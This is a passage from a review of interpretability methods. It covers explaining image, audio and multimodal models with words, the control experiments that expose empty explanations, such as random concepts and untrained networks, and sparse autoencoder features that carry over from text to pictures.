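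A larger version of the model was less likely to answer "malignant" when words such as "collar", "neck" and "teeth" scored highly for a picture. High scores for these words turned out to mean that the picture showed a face or neck, and the word "hair" stood for scalps. The model did give generated pictures of faces and scalps lower probabilities of malignancy than pictures of plain skin, so it could miss cancers on those parts of the body. This comparison is less controlled than the one with ink, because a picture of a face differs from a picture of plain skin in many ways. On chest X-rays, one of the leading words was "wiring", and the images that scored highest on it showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

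In most of these cases, the ranking reflected something the model does respond to, but the word for it was wrong or too narrow. Someone who read only the list would have concluded that the model responds to tattoos. Janizek and colleagues therefore treat the words as hypotheses that a person has to interpret by looking at pictures and then test by altering the pictures. The method also needs the model's gradients, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models they can only query.

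### Sound

Sound classifiers need explanations in words at least as much as image classifiers do, since a highlighted patch of a spectrogram means little to most people. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) describes single neurons of sound models in words. One model captions every clip in a collection, and a language model summarises what the clips that most activate a neuron have in common. The method then deletes from this summary any point that also appears in the summary for the clips that activate the neuron least.

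A separate part of the method picks the best label for a neuron from a fixed list by comparing the labels with the captions. It correctly named all 50 neurons in the last layer of one classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. Using a joint embedding of sound and text instead of captions gave 96% accuracy. On a model whose inner layers had learned without labels, accuracy was 58% with captions and 46% with the joint embedding. Neurons in the middle layers have no known right answer, so the researchers themselves rated the descriptions, and the summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5.

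Wu and colleagues also tested whether classifiers rely on the described neurons, by removing every neuron whose description mentions a chosen sound. If the descriptions are right, the classifier should lose more confidence on that sound than on others. With concepts taken from the summaries, the first classifier's confidence fell by 10.7 for the chosen sound and by 6.8 for the others. With labels from the fixed list, confidence fell slightly more for the other sounds, even though the same labelling method had been perfect in the last layer. A method's accuracy on output neurons is evidently a poor guide to how well it describes neurons in earlier layers.

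*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested its explanations on shortcuts that were known in advance. It trained some classifiers on data with an artificial link between a class and another sound, and others on clean data. Audio language models then described the stretches of sound that mattered to each classifier. The planted sound appeared among the concepts for the classifiers trained on linked data, though sometimes under a vague name such as "continuous sound" for wind. It never appeared for those trained on clean data.

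In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) derive words from acoustic measurements instead of using a language model. A three-second clip is "Soft" if its energy is in the lowest quarter of the training data, and "Bright" if the centre of its frequency spectrum is in the highest quarter. A search program then looks for a logical combination of these words that fits the clips that activate a neuron and excludes those that don't. For instance, one neuron in a music genre classifier responds to clips that are "Bright" and not "Rich".

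On new recordings, statistical tests supported the descriptions of 7 of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer of the genre classifier, and 9 of 32 in an instrument classifier. These matches are less surprising than they would be in a model that takes raw sound as input, because the classifiers receive 57 measurements of each clip and the tags are thresholds on some of the same measurements. Das and Hitzler didn't switch off any neurons, so they didn't test whether a "Bright" neuron influences the predicted genre.

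## Control experiments that catch empty explanations

A method that explains predictions in words will nearly always produce an explanation, even an empty one. To test whether the words mean anything, researchers replace part of the method with something meaningless, such as random strings or an untrained network, and check whether the results get worse. In several influential cases, the results were barely worse.

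### Random words

In 2023, a popular way to improve CLIP as a classifier was to have the language model GPT-3 list typical features of each class. The method compares a picture with several texts for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", instead of only "a photo of a waffle", and averages the similarities. The features also looked like an explanation, because anyone could check which ones matched the picture best.

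In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the features with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives the average accuracy over eight image collections.

| Text that CLIP compares with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name | 57.34% |
| Class name and GPT-3's features for that class | 58.56% |
| Class name and a random set of GPT-3's features, the same for every class | 58.16% |
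| Class name and random words or characters | 58.57% |

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, because many variants of a text give a more robust estimate of the class name's meaning in CLIP. When they used only the best-matching feature instead of the average, accuracy fell. Because every variant contains the class name, adding descriptions such as "round shape" can improve a classifier even if they are not reasons for predicting "waffle".

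The meaning of the text does help somewhat. On two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's features beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Adding a broad category to the random text, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", raised accuracy to 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's features as well raised it to 60.21%. Roth and colleagues suspect that even this last gain comes partly from a different kind of averaging.

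### Random words in concept bottlenecks

Random words can also work in a concept bottleneck, even though it has no class name to rely on. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared random words with attributes generated by GPT-3 in a bird classifier. The random words did just as well with 512 concepts but far worse with 64.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this can happen. In many recent bottlenecks, a matrix W_c turns the image model's activations f(x) into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns those scores into class scores:

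class scores = W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).

Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts, W can be any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are.

Suppose an image model has two activations, a₁ for whiskers and a₂ for wheels, and the right class scores are a₁ for "cat" and a₂ for "car". Someone builds a bottleneck from two irrelevant words, and their scores happen to be

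"jurisprudentes" = a₁ + a₂,  "fifth" = a₁ − a₂.

Half the sum of these scores is a₁ and half their difference is a₂, so the final layer can recover both class scores exactly. The explanation for a cat would then be that the picture scores high on "jurisprudentes" and "fifth", both from the list of Roman law terms Tapli and colleagues used in their own test. Linear bottlenecks with such terms, or with strings of random letters, reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

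Tapli and colleagues then added a nonlinear step to the part of the model that predicts the concepts, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. Irrelevant concepts now lower accuracy by about 25 points on the same classes. Accuracy is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the nonlinear step makes the concepts matter more, but irrelevant ones still carry useful information.

They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, they use entropy to measure how evenly the scores of the 100 highest-scoring concepts are spread. The maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61. On ImageNet pictures, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On bird pictures, the relevant concepts were attributes people had chosen specifically for birds, yet they averaged 4.31, much closer to the 4.49 for Roman law terms. The check therefore seems less useful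 when all the classes look alike.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026), the random concepts had no names. The researchers multiplied an image model's activations by random numbers and trained a classifier on the results. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size. If the activations vary in only m directions, m random concepts are normally enough to reconstruct them exactly, even when there are more than m activations.

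### Labels that give away the class

Random words can also succeed as concepts because of how the concepts are labeled. VLG-CBM, the strongest earlier bottleneck in Shi and colleagues' comparison, labels training images with an object detector, but checks for each concept only in images of the classes that concept is assigned to. Any word that the detector can mark as present only in pictures of cardinals is practically a label for cardinals. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, repeated VLG-CBM's procedure on birds with random words as the concepts. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as the original image model and used only one or two concepts per decision.

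When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better when each decision used few concepts. Their own method takes concepts from a sparse autoencoder and uses GPT-4.1 to name them and label images with them. It clearly beat random words when three to five concepts accounted for 95% of a decision, but had no advantage when it took ten or more.

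This suggests running the random-word control with short explanations, where the meaning of the words can make a measurable difference. The control also has to repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling, because changing only the names of concepts that have already been labelled can't change the accuracy.

### The choice of example data

Researchers call the labelled examples behind a concept vector a probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that different probe datasets gave very different explanations of the same model, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a model recognises cats more reliably than whiskers, it probably doesn't recognise cats by their whiskers. In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts.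 Gordon and colleagues' method uses far more than that for a single picture.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much the wrong examples can mislead. The task was to sort drawings of single objects into 36 kinds, such as red striped squares. They learned the concepts from various sources and tested each bottleneck with two final layers. One was trained on the bottleneck's own concept scores. The other applied the correct rule, for example that "red", "striped" and "square" together mean a red striped square.

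| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Label accuracy, trained layer | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Pictures from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Pictures from the task, labels from the detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

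The trained layer is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. With stripes learned from abstract patterns, the correct rule fails on four objects out of five. With the detector's labels, the rule does hardly better than guessing, which would give 3%. The 85% concept accuracy in that row is weak evidence that the detector works, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and a detector that rarely finds anything will usually be right.

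Random labelling errors do little harm because they cancel out in training, but consistent errors, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, don't cancel. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose to detect consistent errors by correlating them with the image model's activations. However, Grounding DINO scores slightly better than CLIP on this measure even though it did far worse with the correct rule, so the measure can't replace a direct test of the concepts. Their other measure looks more useful and needs no concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell the probe pictures from the task pictures, and the better it succeeds, the worse the concepts transfer (correlation above 0.9).

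CLIP also has trouble with photographs, though its failures and the detector's may be milder there, since shapes on a white background are unusual input for both. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares pictures that contain a concept with pictures that don't, and reports failure rates of 40–50%, with CLIP often scoring the picture without the concept higher. CLIP seems to respond to a concept's association with the class as well as to its presence, so an explanation that takes its concepts from CLIP could name something that isn't in the picture.

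### Leakage

Even a concept score that is always correct can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a bottleneck model predicts whether arthritis is severe from the single concept "bone spurs". Half of the patients have spurs, and half of those are severe cases. The model gives a score of 0.1 to patients without spurs, 0.7 to mild cases with spurs and 0.9 to severe cases. If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", the concept is always correct. The final layer predicts "severe" for scores above 0.8, and it is always correct too. But the stated reason, bone spurs, can't distinguish the severe cases from the mild cases that also have spurs. The model separates them using the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, which the explanation leaves out.

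Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information I, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If c is the true concept, ĉ the model's score for it, y the label and H(y) the uncertainty about the label, the leakage is

I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y),

or zero if the difference is negative. In the example, the score determines the label completely, so the first term is 1. Knowing only whether there are spurs removes 38% of the uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.62.

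Another control is to replace the concept scores with the true values and measure how accurately the model still predicts the labels. In the example, every patient with spurs gets a score of 1, the model calls all of them severe, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Parisini and colleagues ran this test on pairs of real models with equal concept and label accuracy. In one pair, trained on drawings of simple objects, both models were essentially perfect. With the true concept values, one was as accurate as a final layer trained on those values, and the other was 67 percentage points worse. The second model's training had put less weight on getting the concepts right. Across eight datasets or variants, the correlation between the leakage score and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

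When concepts cross modalities, there is a high risk that a concept's score also carries other information, because the scores are often CLIP similarities, as in the bottleneck of Moayeri and colleagues. A picture's similarity to "in a tree" may also reflect which animal is in it, and a final layer can learn to use that information.

### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a strict bottleneck will be bad at recognising reptiles, and few people will want to use it. On this view, leakage is benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga trains models to predict the right label even after someone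 has set all the concepts to their true values.

The argument is persuasive about accuracy but less so about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the prediction with the truth. A strict bottleneck that misclassifies a lizard as a mammal has still used only the concepts on its list, so they account for its wrong answer. With leakage, the concepts account for only part of the answer.

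Espinosa Zarlenga has since co-written a paper showing that the proposed conditions for benign leakage are too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies bottlenecks with an extra channel for information that the concepts miss. The conditions were that this channel holds everything about the label that the concepts leave out, and that each concept's own information stays in its own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet correcting a wrong concept can still increase the model's error by any amount.

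Verghese and colleagues are particularly concerned about users who correct only some of the concepts, since nobody will check hundreds. Suppose a model grades arthritis by counting two signs, bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The patient has only spurs, but the model reports only a narrowed joint, so its count of one happens to be right. If a doctor adds the spurs but doesn't remove the narrowed joint, the model counts two signs and gets the grade wrong. Training for the case where all concepts are correct doesn't prevent this. The researchers therefore add a penalty for any correction that makes the prediction worse, and report that combining it with that training makes such harm much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

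### Untrained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so if a method finds equally convincing concepts in one, it can't be relying on what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of each and then used it to judge which words in new texts had activated the feature.

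In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. But not everything passes the test, since the scores fell to nearly chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every word.

A likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so it can have a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and a description of that feature will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those in the trained model became broader in later layers, a difference the usual scores don't capture. They conclude that the scores are insufficient evidence of learned concepts, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and earlier work on one-layer models and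 on chess had found a clear difference.

Heap and colleagues studied only text, but the same problem could easily arise across modalities. An untrained image network will usually give two blue pictures more similar activations than a blue picture and a red one. A linear map from such a network into CLIP's space could match some direction to "sky" or "sea", and a researcher might conclude that the network had learned that concept when the direction only reflected the colour of the input.

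In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, in another they fixed the weights that determine when a feature is active at random values, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

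| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it reports an intervention, and interventions usually count as the strongest evidence. Some of the more than 70,000 features may be close enough to the right direction by luck. The third version is a fairly loose control, though, since a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as close to its start, which leaves a good deal of room for learning.

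Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance in artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, and all four recovered mostly the common ones. This agrees with the synthetic test of Dhimoïla and colleagues, in which reconstruction was almost perfect but the concepts were wrong.

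### Maps that fit too easily

The last possible source of an empty explanation is the map between the two models. In model stitching, researchers run the first part of one network, pass the result through a small trained layer, and feed it into the last part of another network. Good classification by the combination doesn't prove that the two networks represent similar information, though many have concluded that it does. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by successfully stitching networks trained on other tasks and other modalities into image classifiers trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet. Stitching in random noise also worked, as long as the noise was clustered.

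Suppose that each class has its own cluster of noise. The stitching layer only has to map the "cat" cluster to any point that the second network classifies as "cat", even if the noise contains nothing about whiskers or fur. Similarly, a model of heart traces and a model of heart scans might share only the ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A layer trained on the diagnosis could still join them perfectly, making it look as if the trace model represented the shape of the heart.

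Defenders of stitching have mostly responded by changing how the stitching layer is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) had already recommended training the layer to reproduce the second network's activations rather than to predict the correct labels. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the result of Smith and colleagues and attributes it to ordinary stitching not accounting for which changes in the input each network ignores. It argues that training on labels is too lenient, and that matching activations directly can be too strict because it also penalises differences that the later layers would ignore. Its method trains the stitching layer so that the later layers behave as they do in the original network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained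 network to measure how much the stitching layer has learned by itself.

The aligner of Moayeri and colleagues already uses direct matching, so the result of Smith and colleagues doesn't fully apply to it, but a weaker form of the problem remains. If a classifier and CLIP both separate cats from cars, a map between them that gets only the average of each class right will fit fairly well. That map places every cat near "whiskers", including cats facing away from the camera. A good test would be whether the "whiskers" score also separates cats with visible whiskers from cats whose whiskers are hidden.

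### Controls for a cross-modal claim

- Shuffle the pairs and fit the link again. If the match is as good as before, it came from the flexibility of the map. The comparison needs fresh pairs, because a linear map with 512 inputs can usually fit 500 pairs perfectly even when they are shuffled. Shuffling only within each class shows whether the two modalities share anything beyond the class.
- Replace the concepts with the same number of random ones and repeat everything, including the labelling. This rules out accuracy that has nothing to do with what the concepts mean.
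- Run the method on an untrained copy of the target model. Any match that survives comes from the input data or the structure of the network, and training didn't produce it.
- Test the link on held-out pairs that separate the usual companions, such as cows without grass. This rules out a name that belongs to something that merely tends to appear alongside the concept.
- Remove the concept and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing a random direction of the same size. This rules out a concept that the model represents but doesn't use. De Santis and colleagues give an example in which a model mistook a skin lesion for basal cell carcinoma, partly because of "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. Where possible, it is better to change the input itself, since a concept's score may contain leaked information that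 disappears along with it.

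## Features found in text that respond to pictures

Researchers who fit a map between two models have to show that the fitting didn't create the match. With a large model that accepts both text and pictures, they can avoid this problem by learning features from the model's activations on text alone, then checking whether the same features become active on pictures. Since the features weren't fitted to pictures, a sensible response to a picture is evidence about the model.

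### The Golden Gate Bridge in words and photographs

The best-known result of this kind is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2024. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The autoencoders learned only from text. One feature in the largest autoencoder is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also on photographs of the bridge.

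The researchers looked for pictures that activated the bridge feature and three others, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, and found relevant pictures for each. They also took a photograph of the bridge and listed the features most active on it. Some features are strongly active on almost any picture, so they removed those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

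Starting from the photograph gives the stronger evidence. Someone who starts from a feature can keep trying pictures until one works, but here the bridge feature had to rank above millions of others. (About 12 million of the 34 million features were ever active in a large sample of text.)

Some matches are more abstract. A feature for security flaws in code is also active on pictures of people getting around security measures, and a feature for software backdoors is also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside.

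Templeton and colleagues write that "many" features respond to both text and images, but they give examples rather than a count. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of the four features by how well the text fitted the feature's description, but they ran no equivalent test on pictures. The text nearly always fitted when the activation was strong, and less closely when it was weak. The bridge feature, for instance, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A weak response to a picture may therefore indicate something broader than the feature's name suggests.

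An autoencoder trained on text is also unlikely to learn a feature for something that only image activations contain. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained autoencoders for openly available models on a mixture of image and text data to find both such features and features shared by images and text.

### Faces made of punctuation and code

Tarng and colleagues asked whether Claude models recognise things drawn in text. They used character art, in which letters and punctuation marks form a picture, and SVG, a language for describing drawings, in which a line of code might specify a black circle's position and radius. They had Claude make smiley faces in both formats and removed any comments that could reveal the subject. The eye feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 is active on both kinds of drawing and on prose. They also found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, and in models up to Claude Sonnet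 4.5.

The eye feature depends heavily on context. An "@" by itself doesn't activate it, but an "@" below a forehead made of slashes and an underscore does. In SVG, a circle for the outline of the face is enough context to activate the feature. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, it no longer activated on them, even though the face was otherwise complete.

This makes sense because a language model's activations at any point depend only on the text so far, and at the first line there is no face for the eyes to belong to. The feature therefore follows what the model has inferred about the drawing so far. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. When the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code, one became active. A viewer could see the same dog in both cases, because the order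 of shapes in SVG determines only which ones cover which.

These features sometimes activate on the wrong part of a picture. In a dog drawn by Claude, a mouth feature was most active on the curve that forms the left side of the mouth. When the researchers edited the drawing's code to move the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the feature was most active on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. They compare this to people seeing animals in clouds. They don't know whether the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes was responsible. It is also unclear whether the model mistook the collar for a mouth or the feature represents something looser, such as a shape that could be a mouth.

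#### From smiles to frowns

Tarng and colleagues also tested whether such features can change what a model draws. They gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a similar one. Without steering, the model made a near copy with a slightly lower smile. They then steered it with features found in ordinary sentences about things like smiles and cats. Steering against a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and steering about halfway to that point produced a straight mouth. The same feature also turned a smile into a frown in character art. A "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles.

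The change from smile to frown is striking because SVG code has no word for either. In the original face, the mouth is a curve with both ends at height 60 that bends towards a point at height 80. SVG measures height downwards from the top, so the curve sags in the middle and looks like a smile. Replacing the 80 with 60 would straighten the mouth, and a number below 60 would turn it into a frown. A direction found in sentences about smiling therefore affected the geometry of the drawing.

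A "say" feature is active when the model is about to produce the word it names, so the success of "say smile" is not evidence that the model uses the eye or mouth features that recognise parts of a drawing.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The write-up doesn't report how often steering worked or what effect random directions would have had. The model also receives both kinds of drawing as text, so it may have learned the connection from text alone, for example from drawing code with comments such as "left eye". The study is good evidence that one feature can respond to very different descriptions of an eye, but it doesn't show how the model handles photographs.

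### At which layer do pictures start to match?

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model processes real pictures. Many vision–language models are built by retraining a language model on pictures, which can change the language model's features. Venhoff and colleagues instead left both CLIP's image encoder and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, unchanged. They trained only a linear map between the two, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The map turns each picture into 256 vectors, which the language model processes like tokens, the words and pieces of words it normally takes as input.

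The combined model is reasonably capable. On a test of whether particular objects are in a picture, it was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5, a larger model whose language component was also trained on pictures. Because the language model hadn't changed, the researchers could use existing autoencoders, trained on text, for each of its 26 layers.

They measured three things at every layer:

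- **Reconstruction.** How accurately can the autoencoder rebuild the image tokens?
- **Sparsity.** What share of the features are active on an image token? If the tokens resemble text, only a few should be.
- **Description.** Do the descriptions of the most active features fit the picture? The researchers left out very common features, took the three most active of the rest, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

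For comparison, they ran text containing the same information through the language model. All three measures converged at around layer 18. In earlier layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image tokens poorly and used too many features.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the image encoder's output is badly matched to the early layers. The early image tokens must still carry information the model can use, since the later layers have nothing else from which to build the matching features. Those later layers had learned to process only language, yet they turn the output of a linear map into features with fitting descriptions.

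The description test is lenient, because one match in three is enough. If each description had a 10% chance of fitting an unrelated picture, at least one of the three would fit 27% of the time. Comparing the descriptions with a different picture would have shown how often they match by chance. But the test is equally lenient at every layer, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain the steep rise in the later layers.

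#### A model where the match never comes

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late match in two sizes of Gemma 2 but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. In LLaMA, the image tokens were hard to reconstruct at every layer, and the feature descriptions rarely fitted the images. Late matching is therefore not a general property of language models, though the autoencoders may partly explain the difference, since those for LLaMA came from a different project.

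One could check this without an autoencoder by using the method from *LatentLens* (2026), which compares each image token with the language model's representations of words in full sentences. For example, an image token might be closest to "clocks" in a sentence about a stone tower with gold clocks.

Kravets and colleagues also made the match happen in earlier layers. When training the linear map, they added a penalty for image tokens that the text autoencoders reconstruct badly in the first five layers. The tokens then matched from the first layer, in LLaMA as well. With the smaller Gemma and an image encoder called DINOv2, the share of pictures with a fitting description roughly tripled on average. The fitting descriptions are better evidence of a match than the good reconstruction, because the training never used the descriptions but directly penalized bad reconstruction.

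A feature can fit a picture as a whole and still be most active on the wrong part of it. Kravets and colleagues took features whose descriptions named an object in a photograph and checked whether the image token where each feature was most active came from the part of the photograph showing that object. With the smaller Gemma, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for the I-JEPA encoder, and 20% for CLIP. If the objects filled a fifth of the picture on average, a randomly chosen token would fall on the object as often as CLIP's did.

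With CLIP, a "cat" feature may be most active on the wall behind the cat. Kravets and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP learns to summarise whole pictures and has little need to keep track of where things are. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP but tested only whether a description fitted something in the picture, so they couldn't have detected this problem. An explanation that highlights the most active patch could be quite misleading even when the feature's name is right.

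### Text features in PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA

Other researchers have tried features learned from text on vision–language models whose language half had also been trained on pictures. In a 2024 write-up they call work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues studied a version of LLaVA built on Google's first Gemma model. They used autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on the original language model, and showed the combined model 100 small photographs from each of 100 classes. After removing features active on more than 1,000 pictures, they looked for the features shared by the most pictures in each class. The table shows the top feature for four classes and how many of the 100 pictures in each class shared it.

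| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Recipes and server deployment (30) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Property listings and offices (11) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Boy | Sports teams and community groups (17) | Traditional clothing (87) | Clothing products (89) |
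| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The features in the first layer make no sense and those in later layers are much better, as Venhoff and colleagues also found. But even the later features are often only loosely related to the class. For example, clothing is a reasonable thing to notice in a picture of a boy, but it wouldn't distinguish him from a girl or a man.

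Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features. They report that its F1 score nearly matches the image encoder's 0.85 and far exceeds the 0.48 of a classifier that uses the model's ordinary activations. But the classifier that scored 0.48 uses only the token that marks the end of the image, whereas the features come from all 576 image tokens. The improvement may come more from the extra tokens than from the features. High accuracy also doesn't show that the descriptions are right, since concept bottlenecks with random words can be accurate too.

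Much of the same team later tested PaliGemma 2, Google's vision–language model based on Gemma 2, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used features learned from text to classify the same 100 kinds of small photograph, 102 kinds of flower and 20 Indian dishes. They added up each feature's activity over all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a simple classifier on these yes-or-no values. This way of combining activity had worked well on text, and it worked best on these images.

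They report the scores for pictures only in a chart and call the experiment preliminary. The model also received some text with each picture, which may have caused some of the feature activity. As with LLaVA, the result shows that the features preserve information about pictures, but it doesn't establish that they keep their meaning.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether the same features in LLaVA 1.5 respond to words and pictures. Their autoencoder learned from the model's activations while it captioned pictures, so its features don't come from text alone. They asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, then gave it a picture of a clock to describe, and compared the most active 1% of features. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the same features were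 active in both cases.

However, Olson and colleagues took the picture's features from the model's written answer, not from the image tokens. A description of a round dial with two hands is already text about a clock, so a feature that responds only to text could produce the same overlap. They describe the finding as qualitative and in need of further validation. A useful comparison would be the overlap between the question about clocks and descriptions of other objects.

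### Does the feature keep its meaning?

The second most common feature for clouds at layer 12 was active on 89 of the 100 pictures. Its description, "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure", is not a plausible account of what the model responds to in a picture of the sky.

There are at least two possible explanations. The feature may represent clouds in general, and its description may be too narrow because most of the texts that activated it happened to be about computing. Or it may represent computing in text and the sky in pictures, perhaps because training connected pictures of clouds to the word "cloud" and its associations. In that case it would be a hybrid, like the invented feature that is active on cows in images and on grass in texts.

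Distinguishing these possibilities requires both the texts and the pictures that activate the feature, so one could test it on weather reports and photographs of server rooms. If it responds to weather reports, its description is too narrow. If it doesn't respond to them but still responds to pictures of the sky, its meaning differs between the modalities.

### Is the active feature used?

How strongly a feature is active is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento). They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most important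 but only the 70th most active, and the one for California was 97th. The example involves only text, and they acknowledge that it is somewhat cherry-picked. Still, it gives little reason to assume that the features most active on a picture are the ones that most affect the model's answer.

Kravets and colleagues tested this on pictures by subtracting a text feature, such as "cat", from the image tokens where the object appears. If the language model relies on that feature, it should stop mentioning the cat. With DINOv2 and an ordinary linear map, the subtraction failed on 88 of 100 photographs. With the map trained to suit the text autoencoders, it failed on only 4, although in 49 cases the new description included details that weren't in the picture. For example, after the researchers subtracted the "cat" feature from a picture of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

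Kravets and colleagues edited the first three layers, where the image tokens of a model with an ordinary map don't yet match the text features. The subtraction probably had little to remove, so the 88 failures don't show that such models ignore these features. A fairer test would edit the tokens at around layer 18, where the match appears.

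## Interventions that carry a concept between modalities

Kravets and colleagues subtracted a "cat" feature from a picture, and the model stopped mentioning the cat. This is better evidence that the model uses the feature to represent cats than a match between the feature and the picture. A feature could also match because it responds to something that often appears with cats, such as a sofa, or it could match even though no later layer uses it. In either case, changing only the feature should not make the word "cat" disappear.

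Interventions can also test the link between two modalities. If intervening on a direction learned only from sentences makes a model draw happier faces, the model's image generator must respond to that direction.

### One vector for sentences and pictures

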